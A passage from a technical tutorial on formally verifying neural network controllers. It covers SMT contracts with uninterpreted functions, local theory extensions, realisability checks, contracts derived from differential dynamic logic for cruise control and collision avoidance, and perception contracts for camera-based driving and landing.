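The step applies *f* only once, to s1 and s. Given the contract for that pair of inputs, the solver can treat f(s1, s) as an unknown number, and the remaining problem is linear arithmetic.

### A contract that is slightly too weak

Suppose the engineer replaces 1.25 in the contract with 1.5, perhaps because the network is hard to train. The bound in step 5 becomes 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.5 = 2.25. The next wind shift can add 1, so the proof only shows that the position stays under 3.25, and the induction fails.

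A failed induction doesn't always mean that the system is unsafe, since the step may fail only in states that the car never reaches. In this case, though, the car really can leave the road. Take the hand-built network and add 1.4 to its output, so that it computes s − 2s' + 1.4. It meets the looser contract. The car can then drive like this:

| Step | Shift | Error | Wind w | Position p | Reading s | Output of f | Velocity v |
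|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1 | – | 1 | 3.15 | – | – | – |

After three steps the car is 0.15 units beyond the edge. With any added constant *d* above 1.25, the same wind and errors take the car to 1.75 + *d*, which is more than 3. So 1.25 is the largest constant that works in a contract of this form.

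### Checking a contract that covers infinitely many inputs

The contract in the query begins with "forall", but the procedures for uninterpreted functions and linear arithmetic described earlier work only on formulas without quantifiers. To use a quantified assumption, a solver creates instances of it, which are copies with particular terms in place of x and y. In the car query, the instance with s1 for x and s for y is enough.

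Each instance follows from the contract, so an "unsat" answer is correct whichever instances the solver picked. A "sat" answer is harder to justify, because there are infinitely many possible instances and one that the solver hasn't tried might lead to a contradiction. *On Deciding Local Theory Extensions via E-matching* (Bansal, Reynolds and colleagues, 2015) explains that a solver in this position may keep adding instances forever. With the looser contract, the solver could therefore run forever or return "unknown" instead of giving the engineer a counterexample.

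The solver can safely stop after instantiating a contract like the car's once for each application of *f* in the query, provided that the contract concerns one call at a time and is realisable. The first condition means that the contract never compares the outputs for two different inputs, and the second means that it allows at least one output for every input it covers.

To see why, suppose the solver finds a model of the query with only these instances. The model contains a finite table for *f*, with a row for each input to which the query applies *f*. From this table one can build a complete function *g*:

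- For an input in the table, *g* returns the output in the table.
- For any other input that meets the precondition, *g* returns some output that the contract allows. There is one, because the contract is realisable.
- For all remaining inputs, *g* returns 0.

This function meets the contract on every input. For each input in the table, the solver has already satisfied the contract's instance, and for all other inputs *g* meets the contract by construction. The rest of the query is still true, because it applies *f* only to inputs in the table. So the full query, including the "forall", has a model, and "sat" is the right answer.

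The car with the looser contract shows how this works. A solver might return the state after step 1 of the run above as a counterexample, with this table:

```
f = [(0.65, 0.25) -> 0.35, else -> 0]
```

The table violates the contract when treated as a complete function. For the readings 3.25 and −3.25 it returns its default value, 0, whereas the contract requires an output within 1.5 of −9.75. But only the default value is wrong. If *f* instead returns y − 2x for every pair of readings except (0.65, 0.25), it meets the contract and the counterexample is still valid.

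Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn (2025), in *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata*, state a general version of this result for contracts with several clauses, each with its own precondition. No input may meet more than one precondition, and each clause must allow an output for every input that meets its precondition. Ackermann's reduction can then remove the function symbol, and the resulting formula grows only polynomially with the size of the query.

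An engineer can write the instances into the query by hand and leave out the quantifier. For the car, one assertion about f(s1, s) replaces the "forall". The query then belongs to a class for which solvers always reach an answer.

### Contracts that compare two calls

Some useful requirements compare the controller's outputs on two inputs. An engineer may want the controller to be monotone, so that when the reading is further to one side, the controller never steers less strongly towards the other. The engineer may also want a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in input.

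With such a contract, the outputs in a table constrain each other and also the outputs elsewhere, so one can no longer fill in the missing values independently. Bansal and colleagues give an example with a function on the whole numbers that never decreases:

```
a + b = 1
f(a) + f(b) = 0
for all x, y:  if x <= y then f(x) <= f(y)
```

The query applies *f* to a and b, so there are four instances, one for each way to choose x and y from a and b. A solver given only these instances might return a = 0 and b = 1, with the table [0 → −1, 1 → 1, else → −1]. The full table is not monotone, since f(2) = −1 is less than f(1) = 1. But the rows for 0 and 1 fit a monotone function that returns −1 for inputs below 1 and 1 for all other inputs. The same repair works for every finite table whose rows have outputs that never decrease as the inputs increase. For an input that is not in the table, the function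 returns the largest output in any row below it, or the smallest output in the table if no row is below it.

If these instances are always enough for a set of axioms, the axioms are called a local theory extension, a notion Sofronie-Stokkermans introduced. The usual way to prove that axioms are local is to show that every partial function satisfying them extends to a total function that also satisfies them. *Parametric Systems* (2019) uses this argument for functions with bounds and for monotone functions.

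Whether axioms are local can depend on how the engineer writes them. Over the whole numbers, "f(x) ≤ f(x + 1) for all x" means the same as the monotonicity axiom above, but Bansal and colleagues point out that it isn't local. Suppose a query contains f(a) > f(a + 2), which no monotone function satisfies. To find the contradiction, the solver needs the term f(a + 1), which isn't in the query. If it uses only the terms already there, it has no instance of the axiom to add and wrongly returns "sat".

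Whether an axiom is local also depends on the type of the numbers. The strict axiom "if x < y then f(x) < f(y)" is local over the real numbers but not over the whole numbers. A table with f(0) = 0 and f(2) = 1 satisfies it, but f(1) would have to be a whole number strictly between 0 and 1, and there is none. In both examples, the missing instances can cause a false alarm but never a false proof.

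Under a Lipschitz bound, the outputs for two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. Congruence is the special case in which the distance is zero. Unlike congruence, a Lipschitz bound also constrains the outputs when the inputs are unequal. For example, the new sensor reading might be 0.5 on one occasion and 0.5001 on another, with the same previous reading on both. If the controller's output changes at most twice as fast as the new reading, the two outputs differ by at most 0.0002.

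Here, too, a finite table that respects the bound extends to a complete function, which one can write down with t₁, t₂ and so on for the inputs in the table:

```
g(x) = the smallest of the values  f(tᵢ) + L * distance(x, tᵢ)
```

If the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each input, *g* is piecewise linear, so some ReLU network computes it. A counterexample of this kind therefore describes a network that someone could build.

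Requirements that are each local may not be local together. Suppose *f* takes one real number and has a Lipschitz bound with L = 1, and the contract also requires f(x) ≥ 10 whenever x ≥ 1. A query that contains f(0) = 0 is consistent with every instance for the input 0. But no such function exists, because the bound and f(0) = 0 force f(1) ≤ 1, while the contract requires f(1) ≥ 10. *On combinations of local theory extensions* (2008) lists some combinations that stay local, including monotone functions with suitable bounds. For contracts on two different networks, however, *On Symbol Elimination and Uniform Interpolation in Theory Extensions* (2025) states that contracts that are each local stay local together, under mild conditions on how the engineer writes them.

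Contracts that compare two calls also require more computation. If a query applies *f* a thousand times, a contract about single calls needs a thousand instances, while a contract that compares two calls needs a million. Bansal and colleagues found that generating all instances at the start took too much computation to be practical for many verification problems. Their method uses E-matching, in which the solver searches the formula for terms that fit a pattern such as f(x) and adds instances as it goes.

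### How an impossible contract proves everything

The system proof relies on the contract being realisable even more than the argument about instances did. If no function meets the contract, the statement "for every f, if contract(f) then Φ(W(S(f)))" is vacuously true for any Φ.

Suppose that one engineer wants the car to steer gently and another wants it to react firmly near the edge of the road. They write this contract:

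```
for all readings:     -1 <= f(s', s) <= 1
if s' >= 2   then     f(s', s) <= -2
if s' <= -2  then     f(s', s) >= 2
```

Each line is reasonable alone, but for a reading of 2 or more, no output satisfies both the first line and the second. The engineers ask the solver whether the car can be off the road after one step, starting from any position, velocity and wind. If the new position is above 3, the new reading is above 2.75, so no output satisfies the contract. The same happens on the other side of the road. The solver therefore returns "unsat", and the car seems to be safe after every step.

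The proof holds even for a car that starts in the middle of the road in still air with a sideways velocity of 100, although that car is at least 99 units from the centre line one step later. By asserting the contract, the engineers have in effect assumed that the sensor reading is always below 2.

Solvers don't warn about this. Barrett and colleagues note that SMT-LIB even accepts a recursive definition of f(x) as "not f(x)", which makes every later query unsatisfiable.

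The other half of the decomposition, proving contract(N), offers some protection. No network meets an impossible contract, so this proof cannot succeed, and the engineers never get a false theorem about a real network. But they may finish the system proof long before they have a network, and then spend weeks trying to train one to meet the contract.

A contradictory contract can also affect other proofs in a theorem prover. Daggitt and colleagues export the contract to Rocq and Imandra as an axiom. If that axiom were contradictory, a user could prove any statement in a file that imports it. In Isabelle/HOL, they make the contract an assumption of a locale, which is a named context for theorems, so a contradiction would affect only the theorems that depend on the locale's assumptions.

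### Checking that a contract is realisable

Contracts that no implementation can satisfy are easy to write by accident. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) reports an exercise from a graduate course on software architecture. Six teams of four students wrote contracts for the two subsystems of a microwave oven, the heating element and the display panel, and used them to prove three safety requirements for the whole oven. All six teams completed the proofs, but only one team had written contracts that could be implemented.

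One of the other teams required the remaining cooking time to go down while the oven is cooking. It also required the time to stay the same if the keypad is enabled and nobody presses a button. If the oven is cooking with its keypad enabled and nobody presses a button, no value for the remaining time satisfies both requirements.

Professional engineers also write unrealisable contracts by mistake. *Machine-Checked Proofs For Realizability Checking Algorithms* (2015) mentions two large projects, a medical device and a flight control system, in which the tools found some that nobody had noticed.

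The students' software already included a check, but it was the wrong one. It tested whether the requirements were consistent, which means that they can all hold in at least one situation. Realisability is a stronger condition:

```
consistent:   for some input, there is an allowed output
realisable:   for every input the contract covers, there is an allowed output
```

The contradictory contract for the car is still satisfiable, since a reading of 0 and an output of 0 satisfy all three lines. The contradiction arises only for readings near the edge of the road, where safety matters most.

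To test a contract about single calls, the engineer asks the solver for an input that the contract covers but for which it allows no output. For the car's original contract, the query is:

```
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const y Real)
(assert (<= (- 3.25) x 3.25))
(assert (<= (- 3.25) y 3.25))
(assert (forall ((z Real))
  (not (< (- 1.25) (+ z (* 2.0 x) (- y)) 1.25))))
(check-sat)   ; unsat
```

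The query no longer contains the symbol *f*, and z stands for a possible output. It still contains a quantifier, but linear arithmetic over the real numbers is decidable even with quantifiers. "Unsat" means that every pair of readings has an allowed output. For the contradictory contract, the corresponding query would return "sat" with a reading such as x = 2, which shows the engineers where their requirements conflict.

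This test is enough for a network whose output depends only on its current input. A component with memory can reach a point where its earlier outputs leave it no allowed output. Gacek and colleagues give the example of a counter that must go down by 1 at every step and never fall below 0. If it starts at 100, it can meet its contract for 100 steps, but then it has no allowed value left. Their definition therefore requires that the component can continue to respond forever. Their practical algorithm can reject a realisable contract, although this never happened in their case studies.

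The test is also not enough for contracts that compare two calls. If the contract requires f(0) = 0, f(1) = 10 and a Lipschitz bound with L = 1, each input has an allowed output by itself, but no function satisfies all the requirements. The surest test is to find one function that meets the whole contract. For the car, the hand-built network is such a function. For the drug-delivery system, Daggitt and colleagues trained and verified a ReLU network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons to show that some network could meet their specification.

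## Where the contract comes from

The margin of 1.25 in the car's contract is the largest for which the system proof works. A smaller margin would make the proof easier but the network harder to train. If the contract required exactly s − 2s', the hand-built network would still meet it, but a trained network almost certainly would not, because it only approximates its target. Engineers therefore look for the weakest contract that still implies the system is safe.

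Intuition is a poor guide to choosing the contract. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) criticises earlier verification work for checking properties designers wrote by hand, without considering how the controller and its surroundings affect each other over time. A network can satisfy all of these properties and still steer a vehicle into an accident.

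### Working backwards from the system proof

For the car in the crosswind, one can calculate the contract from the invariant. The condition |p + v + w| < 2 must hold again after every step, and the new value of the sum is 2p' − p + f(s', s). The controller receives only the readings s' and s, each within 0.25 of the true position, so 2p' − p can be any value within 0.75 of 2s' − s.

```
required:               |2p' - p + f(s', s)| < 2
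worst sensor errors:    2p' - p = 2s' - s ± 0.75
resulting contract:     |f(s', s) + 2s' - s| < 1.25
```

For readings less than 2.75 from the centre line, any weaker condition would permit an output that breaks the invariant. Closer to the edge, the contract is slightly stricter than necessary, because the invariant rules out positions beyond 3, so some sensor errors cannot occur there.

This took three lines because the car's equations are linear and time advances in steps. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) applies the same idea to systems that move continuously. Its method, VerSAILLE, starts from a safety proof in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs whose variables can also change according to differential equations.

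Their main example is adaptive cruise control. A car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let *p* be the gap between them and *v* the speed at which the gap is closing. At least once every *T* seconds, the controller chooses an acceleration *a* between −B (the hardest braking) and A.

The engineer begins with a control envelope, which lists the permitted actions in each situation without choosing one:

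```
brake at the full rate B       always permitted
keep the speed constant        if  2B(p - Tv) > v²
any a between -B and A         if  2B(p - Tv - aT²/2) > (v + aT)²
                               and no crash occurs within the T seconds
```

Braking at rate B from closing speed *v* uses up v²/(2B) of the gap. Under the conditions, the car may therefore do something other than brake now only if it will still have room to stop when the controller next chooses an action. With KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, Teuber and colleagues prove that the gap stays positive forever, whichever permitted actions the controller takes. The invariant is p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v², which means full braking would still prevent a crash.

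Next, a technique called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a monitor, a formula that relates the current situation to the chosen action. If the formula is true, the envelope permits the action. Engineers can also evaluate the monitor while the car drives. In the experiments, B is 100 and T is 0.1. With a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, the invariant holds because 2 × 100 × 5 = 1000 is more than 25² = 625. The envelope forbids keeping the speed constant, because 2 × 100 × (5 − 2.5) = 500 is less than 625. The monitor accepts any braking rate from about 21.6 up to 100, so a network can choose from a wide range of rates even when the gap is small.

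The invariant and the monitor together form the contract, with the invariant as the precondition and the monitor as the postcondition. To check it on a trained network *g*, a neural network verifier looks for a violation:

```
p > 0  and  2Bp >= v²          the invariant holds
a = g(p, v)                    the network chooses an action
not monitor(p, v, a)           the envelope forbids it
```

According to the soundness theorem, if a sound verifier returns "unsat", the car with this network never crashes, however long it drives. The proof is by induction over the controller's decisions, and the car starts inside the invariant. At each decision, the network's action satisfies the monitor, so the envelope could have taken the same action, and the envelope's proof shows that the car is still inside the invariant at the next decision. The argument doesn't need congruence, because the envelope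 may choose different actions in the same situation.

Teuber and colleagues trained their networks on gaps up to 100 and relative speeds up to 200, and they limit the contract to these ranges. To keep the theorem valid, they add a test to the physical model that discards every run in which a value leaves its range. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a car that falls more than 100 behind. The crosswind guarantee has no such exception, because the induction itself proves that the readings stay within 3.25.

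### What the derived contracts revealed

A network with four layers of 64 neurons failed the cruise-control contract. It output forbidden actions for about 3% of its inputs, and Teuber and colleagues found that one of them, near a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, led to a crash. They then continued training, starting about 13% of the runs in regions where the verifier had found violations. After two rounds, the network met the contract everywhere except at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake could take over.

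Teuber and colleagues also tested networks for airborne collision avoidance, which tell a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes near. They reused the envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved for this task. Each network had six hidden layers of 45 neurons. They examined eight cases, which differ in the advice the pilot is already following, and assumed that the other aircraft was in level flight.

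Only two of the eight were safe, those where the previous advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend". Each proof took about 20 minutes. In the other six, the verifier found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one of them, the pilot is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute on the network's advice when the advice changes to a descent, and six seconds later the two aircraft have a near mid-air collision. The two safe results hold only if the other aircraft flies level. When Teuber and colleagues let it climb or descend, they found counterexamples in those two cases as well.

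Ordinary testing can miss such failures. In a third experiment, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in turbulent wind. It flew 30,000 time steps without a crash, yet the verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulator drew the turbulence uniformly at random, which almost never produces the particular sequences of gusts that expose the bad decisions.

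However, working backwards requires a physical model and an envelope that has already been proved safe. The envelope should also permit as much as possible, because the network must learn to avoid every action it forbids, even the safe ones. The contracts can also be complicated. Those for collision avoidance contained up to 112 different elementary conditions, many of them non-linear. Standard neural network verifiers don't accept non-linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues had to build their own tool.

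Later work has extended the method to harder traffic and to easier envelopes. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves an envelope for a car on a single highway lane with other cars ahead or behind, whose speeds can vary. It then checks two networks trained in a standard driving simulator and finds numerous counterexamples. These arose partly because the simulator did not behave as its own specification said, so the networks were trained under different behavior from what the contract assumed.

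*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) reduces the work of proving an envelope. It establishes an invariant with reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system can reach within a limited time, and then proves in differential dynamic logic that the invariant guarantees safety for unlimited time.

### Guessing the contract from simulations

Engineers can also derive a candidate contract from simulations and then try to prove it. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) did this for a model racing car. They divided the track into five kinds of segment, a straight and four kinds of turn, and trained a separate network for each. Under the contract for a segment, a car that enters within one region of positions, speeds and angles leaves within another without touching the walls.

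An algorithm guesses the regions from simulated runs. Each crash shows that its starting state can't belong to the entry region, and each successful run links a starting state to a later one. The algorithm looks for boxes consistent with all the runs so far, and a verification tool then tries to prove the contract. A bad guess only wastes time, because the proof fails. If the proof succeeds and the exit region of every segment leads safely into the entry region of every other, the car can complete any track built from the five kinds of segment.

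The method works because there is a formula for what the car senses. Its laser scanner measures 1,081 distances, each to the nearest wall in a known direction, and geometry determines all of them from the car's position. If the car used a camera instead, no such formula would be available.

### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

Suppose a car has to brake for pedestrians, and a network detects them in the camera image. The natural contract is "if the image shows a pedestrian, the network reports one". Its precondition would have to be a formula over perhaps a million pixel values, and nobody knows how to write it. If someone did, the car could evaluate the formula and would not need the network. Defining the precondition with a second network doesn't help, because one would then have to check whether that network recognises pedestrians.

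Engineers can write other contracts on pixels. A common one requires the network's answer to stay the same if no pixel of a particular labelled photograph changes by more than a small amount. A verifier can check this, but the contract covers only images close to that photograph, so it gives no guarantee for images of other pedestrians.

The safety requirement itself is easy to state. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) observes that everyone knows what it means for a car to stay in its lane, even though a lane is hard to define by pixel brightness. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about collision avoidance and traffic rules, which concern objects and their positions.

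### Perception contracts

A perception contract avoids pixels altogether. It relates the true state of the world, such as the car's actual position in its lane, to the estimate that comes out of the camera and network. Formally it is a map *M* that assigns to each true state *x* a set M(x) of possible estimates. With *h* for the whole chain from camera to estimate and *e* for the environment, such as the light and the weather, it has to meet two requirements:

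```
coverage:   for all x and e in the chosen ranges,  h(x, e) is in M(x)
safety:     the system is safe when perception may return
            any estimate in M(x)
```

Coverage, known in the literature as "conformance", corresponds to the statement contract(N), and the safety requirement corresponds to the proof for every *f*. The uninterpreted function now takes the true state and the environment as inputs, although the car's software never receives either.

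The crosswind car already relies on such a contract, since the sensor reading is within 0.25 of the true position. If a camera and a network replaced the sensor, someone would have to show that their estimate is equally good. A worse estimate would leave less room for the controller. In the induction, the two sensor errors contribute up to three times the error bound, and the controller's deviation from s − 2s' is added to that:

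```
3 * (sensor error) + (controller deviation) <= 2
```

The controller may deviate by up to 1.25 when the error is 0.25. This limit falls to 0.8 at an error of 0.4 and to zero at an error of two thirds.

Hsieh and colleagues built perception contracts for a simulated electric car that finds its lane with a network called LaneNet. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into cells and used regression on at least 300 images per cell to find the network's typical estimate. They then drew the largest circle around that estimate that contained no estimate that could break the invariant. To check the safety requirement, they replaced the perception code with a function that may return any value within the contract, and verified the result with the program checker CBMC.

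Coverage was only measured empirically, on simulated images. In the finest division, it exceeded 90% in several cells. Some of the lowest coverage was in cells where the car was centered in the lane and pointing straight ahead. The invariant required that the car's deviation never increase, and a car with no deviation can satisfy this only if the network's estimate is perfect. The contract was therefore strictest where the car was in the least danger, which is a fault in the invariant, not the network.

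### A landing aircraft

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to an aircraft that lands using a camera. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric algorithm computes the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The aircraft must stay inside a sequence of shrinking boxes from 2.3 kilometres out to touchdown. The environment consists of the ambient brightness and the sun's angle.

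The algorithm fits a contract to sampled images and computes which states the aircraft could reach under it. If some of these states lie outside the boxes, the algorithm removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors, divides the starting positions into smaller sets and tries again. After 12 rounds, it had found a set of conditions for which the safety requirement holds. One of the excluded regions had nearly normal ambient light, but glare from the sun hid the runway points. The exclusions seem justified, since eight out of ten simulated landings in the excluded conditions left the boxes.

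The safety requirement is therefore proved, but coverage is not. On about 40,000 samples, 92.4% of the estimates lay within the contract. Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the true rate:

```
true coverage >= measured coverage - sqrt( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )
with probability at least 1 - δ
```

For n = 40,000 and δ = 0.001 the last term is 0.009, so the true coverage would be at least 91.5%. Strictly, the inequality applies only if the contract is chosen before the samples are drawn, but the algorithm fits the contract to the samples. Testing the contract on a fresh set of images would give a more reliable figure.

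Even a firm 91.5% would not mean that 91.5% of landings are safe, because the theorem about the whole system applies only if every estimate lies within the contract, and a landing involves about a thousand estimates. In 30 further simulated landings, 410 of 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, an average of almost 14 per landing. All 30 aircraft landed safely, but the theorem did not guarantee that they would. Hsieh and colleagues warn against the same misreading of their own percentages.

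### Correcting the estimate during the drive

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses perception contracts in reverse. A car has the estimate but not the true state, so the method computes all the true states that could have produced the estimate. The car then acts as if it were in the most dangerous of them. If the contract covers the network's behaviour, and if an action that is safe in the most dangerous state is also safe in the others, the car provably stays within its invariant.

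The tests used a driving simulator with three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers, which makes 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but with its real perception networks it crashed or left its lane in 45, which were all the scenarios with fog and rain. The correction prevented the failure in 33 of those 45 and made those 33 drives only 2.8% longer on average.

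The other 12 failed because the theorem's assumption did not hold. Miao and colleagues had learned the sets of possible states from about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates, and on test data the true state was in the set 91.2% of the time. In the logs of all 12 failures, they found moments when the true state was outside the set. They note that any method that learns the sets from data has this problem.

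### Other ways to specify perception, and their costs

One could prove coverage if there were a formula that mapped states to images. Hsieh and colleagues describe 2021 work in which Katz and colleagues trained a generative network to produce the image a camera would record in a given state. Joining this network to the perception network gives a single network from states to estimates, which a verifier can analyse and whose inputs are few and have a clear meaning. But the proof covers only the images that the generator produces, so testing is again needed to check whether a real camera could record others. A contract proved relative to a simulator has the same limitation.

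For some scenes, an expert can write the formula by hand. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of a landing system that derives the image of the runway from the geometry of the camera. This approach gives strong guarantees, but it takes expertise and works for only one application. It is feasible for a runway because the runway's shape and markings are known in advance, which is not true of pedestrians.

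A more modest approach is to assume a bound on the perception error and design the controller to tolerate it. *VISION-SLS* (2026) plans a vehicle's path and its controller together, which also steers the vehicle toward places where its perception is accurate. On a simulated racing car, this method was safe in 100% of runs, compared with 93% for an earlier method. The guarantee holds only if the error bound, which comes from calibration data, is valid.

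Conformal prediction makes the uncertainty of such a bound explicit. The engineer measures the errors on a set of calibration images and chooses a bound that, say, 99% of them fall within. If new images come from the same source as the calibration images, the error on a new image has about a 1% chance of exceeding the bound. This guarantee applies to a single image, and at ten images per second, errors would break the contract about once every ten seconds. To make a claim about a whole drive, the engineer needs a much looser bound or a system proof that tolerates occasional violations.

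All the statistical methods also assume that conditions on the road match those in the data. Li and colleagues list this as a limit of their work, since a contract learned under one distribution of light and weather may not hold under another. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend that a perception contract state its assumptions about sensors and surroundings, and that the component report "unknown" when those assumptions fail, though they add that writing down such a contract does not guarantee anything by itself.

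## Why the solver cannot derive the contract from the network's own formula

All the contracts so far came from outside the network. Engineers derived them from a system proof or fitted them to simulations and images. But a trained network is itself a formula that fixes the output for every input. Replacing it with an uninterpreted symbol discards that formula, and engineers then write a contract by hand to constrain the symbol.

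An SMT solver that applied unification to a network's outputs would prove false statements. The common explanation for treating a network as an uninterpreted function, that it has no syntactic structure to unify against, is partly right about the structure but relies on the wrong operation.

### Unification, congruence closure and matching

Unification looks for values of the variables that make two expressions identical, symbol for symbol. It compares the expressions piece by piece. In f(1, y) = f(x, 2), both sides start with f, so it equates the first arguments and then the second ones. This gives x = 1 and y = 2, which makes both sides f(1, 2). Compilers for languages such as Haskell use unification to infer types. If "list of a" and "list of Int" must be the same type, then a must be Int, because lists with different element types have different types.

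Networks are different because many inputs can lead to the same output. The hand-built controller returns y − 2x for a new reading x and a previous reading y, so f(1, y) = f(x, 2) means y − 2 = 2 − 2x. The unifier's answer, x = 1 and y = 2, is one solution, but x = 0 and y = 4 is another, and there are infinitely many more.

Inferring x = 1 from the equation would therefore be a mistake, and could be dangerous in the car. The controller returns 0 when both readings are 0, but also when the new reading is 1 and the previous one was 2, because the car is then already moving back towards the centre. A solver that used the unifier's step could wrongly conclude that a car whose controller returns 0 is always within 0.25 of the centre line. Different training would not help, because ReLU networks are continuous, and every continuous function from two real numbers to one returns the same value for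 at least two different inputs.

Unification also rejects equations that a network can satisfy. It finds no solution for x = f(x, x), because replacing x with f(x, x) would go on forever. The hand-built controller satisfies this equation at x = 0.

Solvers use congruence closure and matching instead. Congruence closure infers equal results from equal arguments, but never the reverse. Matching, the basis of the E-matching described earlier, looks for terms in the query that fit a pattern from a quantified fact, such as the contract. It assigns values only to the variables in the pattern.

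| Operation | What it looks for | Result for f(1, y) = f(x, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Unification | values that make both sides identical | x = 1, y = 2 |
| Congruence closure | terms that must be equal | f(1, y) and f(x, 2) are in one class; nothing about x or y |
| Matching with the pattern f(a, b) | terms that fit the pattern | a = 1, b = y for the left side; a = x, b = 2 for the right |

Matching is safe because a quantified fact holds for any values the solver inserts. Some automatic provers use unification to choose instances of two general statements at once, which is safe for the same reason.

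The solver needs only the bare symbol *f* to match the contract's pattern. In the car's induction query, for example, the pattern matches the term f(s1, s).

### What a definition adds

For ordinary code, a prover can also get facts from the definition. The car's software rescales a reading *s* to (s + 4)/8. The prover can unfold a call to this code, which means replacing the call with the formula, and then apply what it has proved about addition and division. An uninterpreted symbol has no definition to unfold, but a trained network does. For the hand-built controller, unfolding works well:

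```
definition:   f(x, y) = max(0, y - 2x) - max(0, 2x - y)
lemma:        max(0, a) - max(0, -a) = a     for every a
result:       f(x, y) = y - 2x
```

The lemma fits the definition with y − 2x for *a*, and the contract follows at once. But training almost never produces such tidy weights. A trained version might look like this:

```
h1 = max(0, 0.98y - 2.03x + 0.01)
h2 = max(0, 1.97x - 1.01y + 0.02)
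output = h1 - h2
```

The contract requires the output to stay within 1.25 of y − 2x. The network still meets the contract, but the lemma no longer applies because the arguments of the two neurons are not exact opposites. To prove that the contract holds, the solver has to go through the cases in which each neuron is zero or positive.

| h1 | h2 | Output minus (y − 2x) |
|---|---|---|
| positive | zero | 0.01 − 0.03x − 0.02y |
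| zero | positive | 0.03x + 0.01y − 0.02 |
| positive | positive | 0.99y − 2x − 0.01 |
| zero | zero | 2x − y |

For readings up to 3.25 in size, the first two differences are less than 0.18. The last two could be large for arbitrary readings, but the conditions on the neurons also keep them below 0.18. A solver can check all four cases almost instantly with linear arithmetic.

A solver can in principle check a contract against a network's formula, but it has no shortcut for doing so. When engineers prove something about ordinary software, they state lemmas about quantities such as distance and speed, and the prover finds the terms that compute them. In a trained network, no part of the formula represents the car's distance from the edge, so the prover cannot match a lemma about that distance to any term.

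Daggitt and colleagues accept that their method rules out reasoning about the network's internal structure within a theorem prover. They know of no practical system whose proof needs such reasoning. If one did, they expect engineers could split the network into parts and write a specification for each.

### Writing the formula into the query

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, describe how to replace the symbol *f* with the network's formula. They give each neuron a variable X for its output and an auxiliary variable Y for its weighted sum. A ReLU neuron then needs three conditions:

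```
Y = the weighted sum of the neuron's inputs
if Y <= 0  then  X = 0
if Y > 0   then  X = Y
```

The formula for the whole network joins these conditions with "and". Xie and colleagues prove that, for a given input, only the values the network computes satisfy this formula. The formula uses only linear arithmetic, so a general SMT solver can handle it.

The separate variables keep the formula short. In a network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 10 neurons each, and 10 outputs, the weighted sums contain 8,140 products if each neuron has its own variable. Without these variables, each neuron's formula would appear wherever a later neuron uses its output. The formula for a single output would then contain 1,000 copies of first-layer neurons' formulas, with 784 products in each.

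Variables do not reduce the number of cases. Each ReLU neuron's output can be zero or positive, so *n* neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations. How many can occur depends on the number of inputs. With the car's two readings, 100 neurons in a first layer correspond to 100 lines that divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions. With 784 inputs, all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations are possible.

Xie and colleagues wanted to verify properties that nobody can write as formulas over pixels, such as "if there is a stop sign, the car brakes". They trained a second network to detect the sign and put both networks' formulas into one query. They tested this on images of handwritten digits and traffic signs, shrinking some of them to keep the problem manageable. Their largest networks had three hidden layers of 35 neurons.

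One property was that the main network reports a particular class whenever the second network detects it. The tool proved this for every pair of traffic-sign networks. For the digit networks, it found counterexamples in every case except one, which exceeded the 30-minute limit. A successful proof shows that the two networks agree, but both could still miss the same sign, so Xie and colleagues recommend training the second network on different data.

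Unlike the bare symbol, the written-out formula also limits the proof to one set of weights and must be copied for each call to the network, since each call has its own neuron values. A query about three steps of driving therefore needs three copies. Specialised verifiers search the cases much more efficiently than a general SMT solver, but they too need the weights.

It is also unclear which formula to write, because engineers usually store trained networks in ONNX, a file format that has no formal definition of what its operators compute. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of convolution, an operator common in image networks. The ONNX documentation's entire description of the calculation is that convolution "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". For other operators, the documentation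 refers readers to the software packages that implement them.

### Defining the network inside a theorem prover

One could define the operators precisely in an interactive theorem prover and build the network there. The early attempts used Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and supported only three operators. According to Daggitt and colleagues, they all had trouble with larger networks, both in verification and in type checking, which only confirms that the definitions are well formed.

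The limit of three operators no longer holds. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines many more in the theorem prover Lean, including convolution and attention, the core operator of large language models. It can also train a network and prove that the framework correctly computes the derivatives needed for training.

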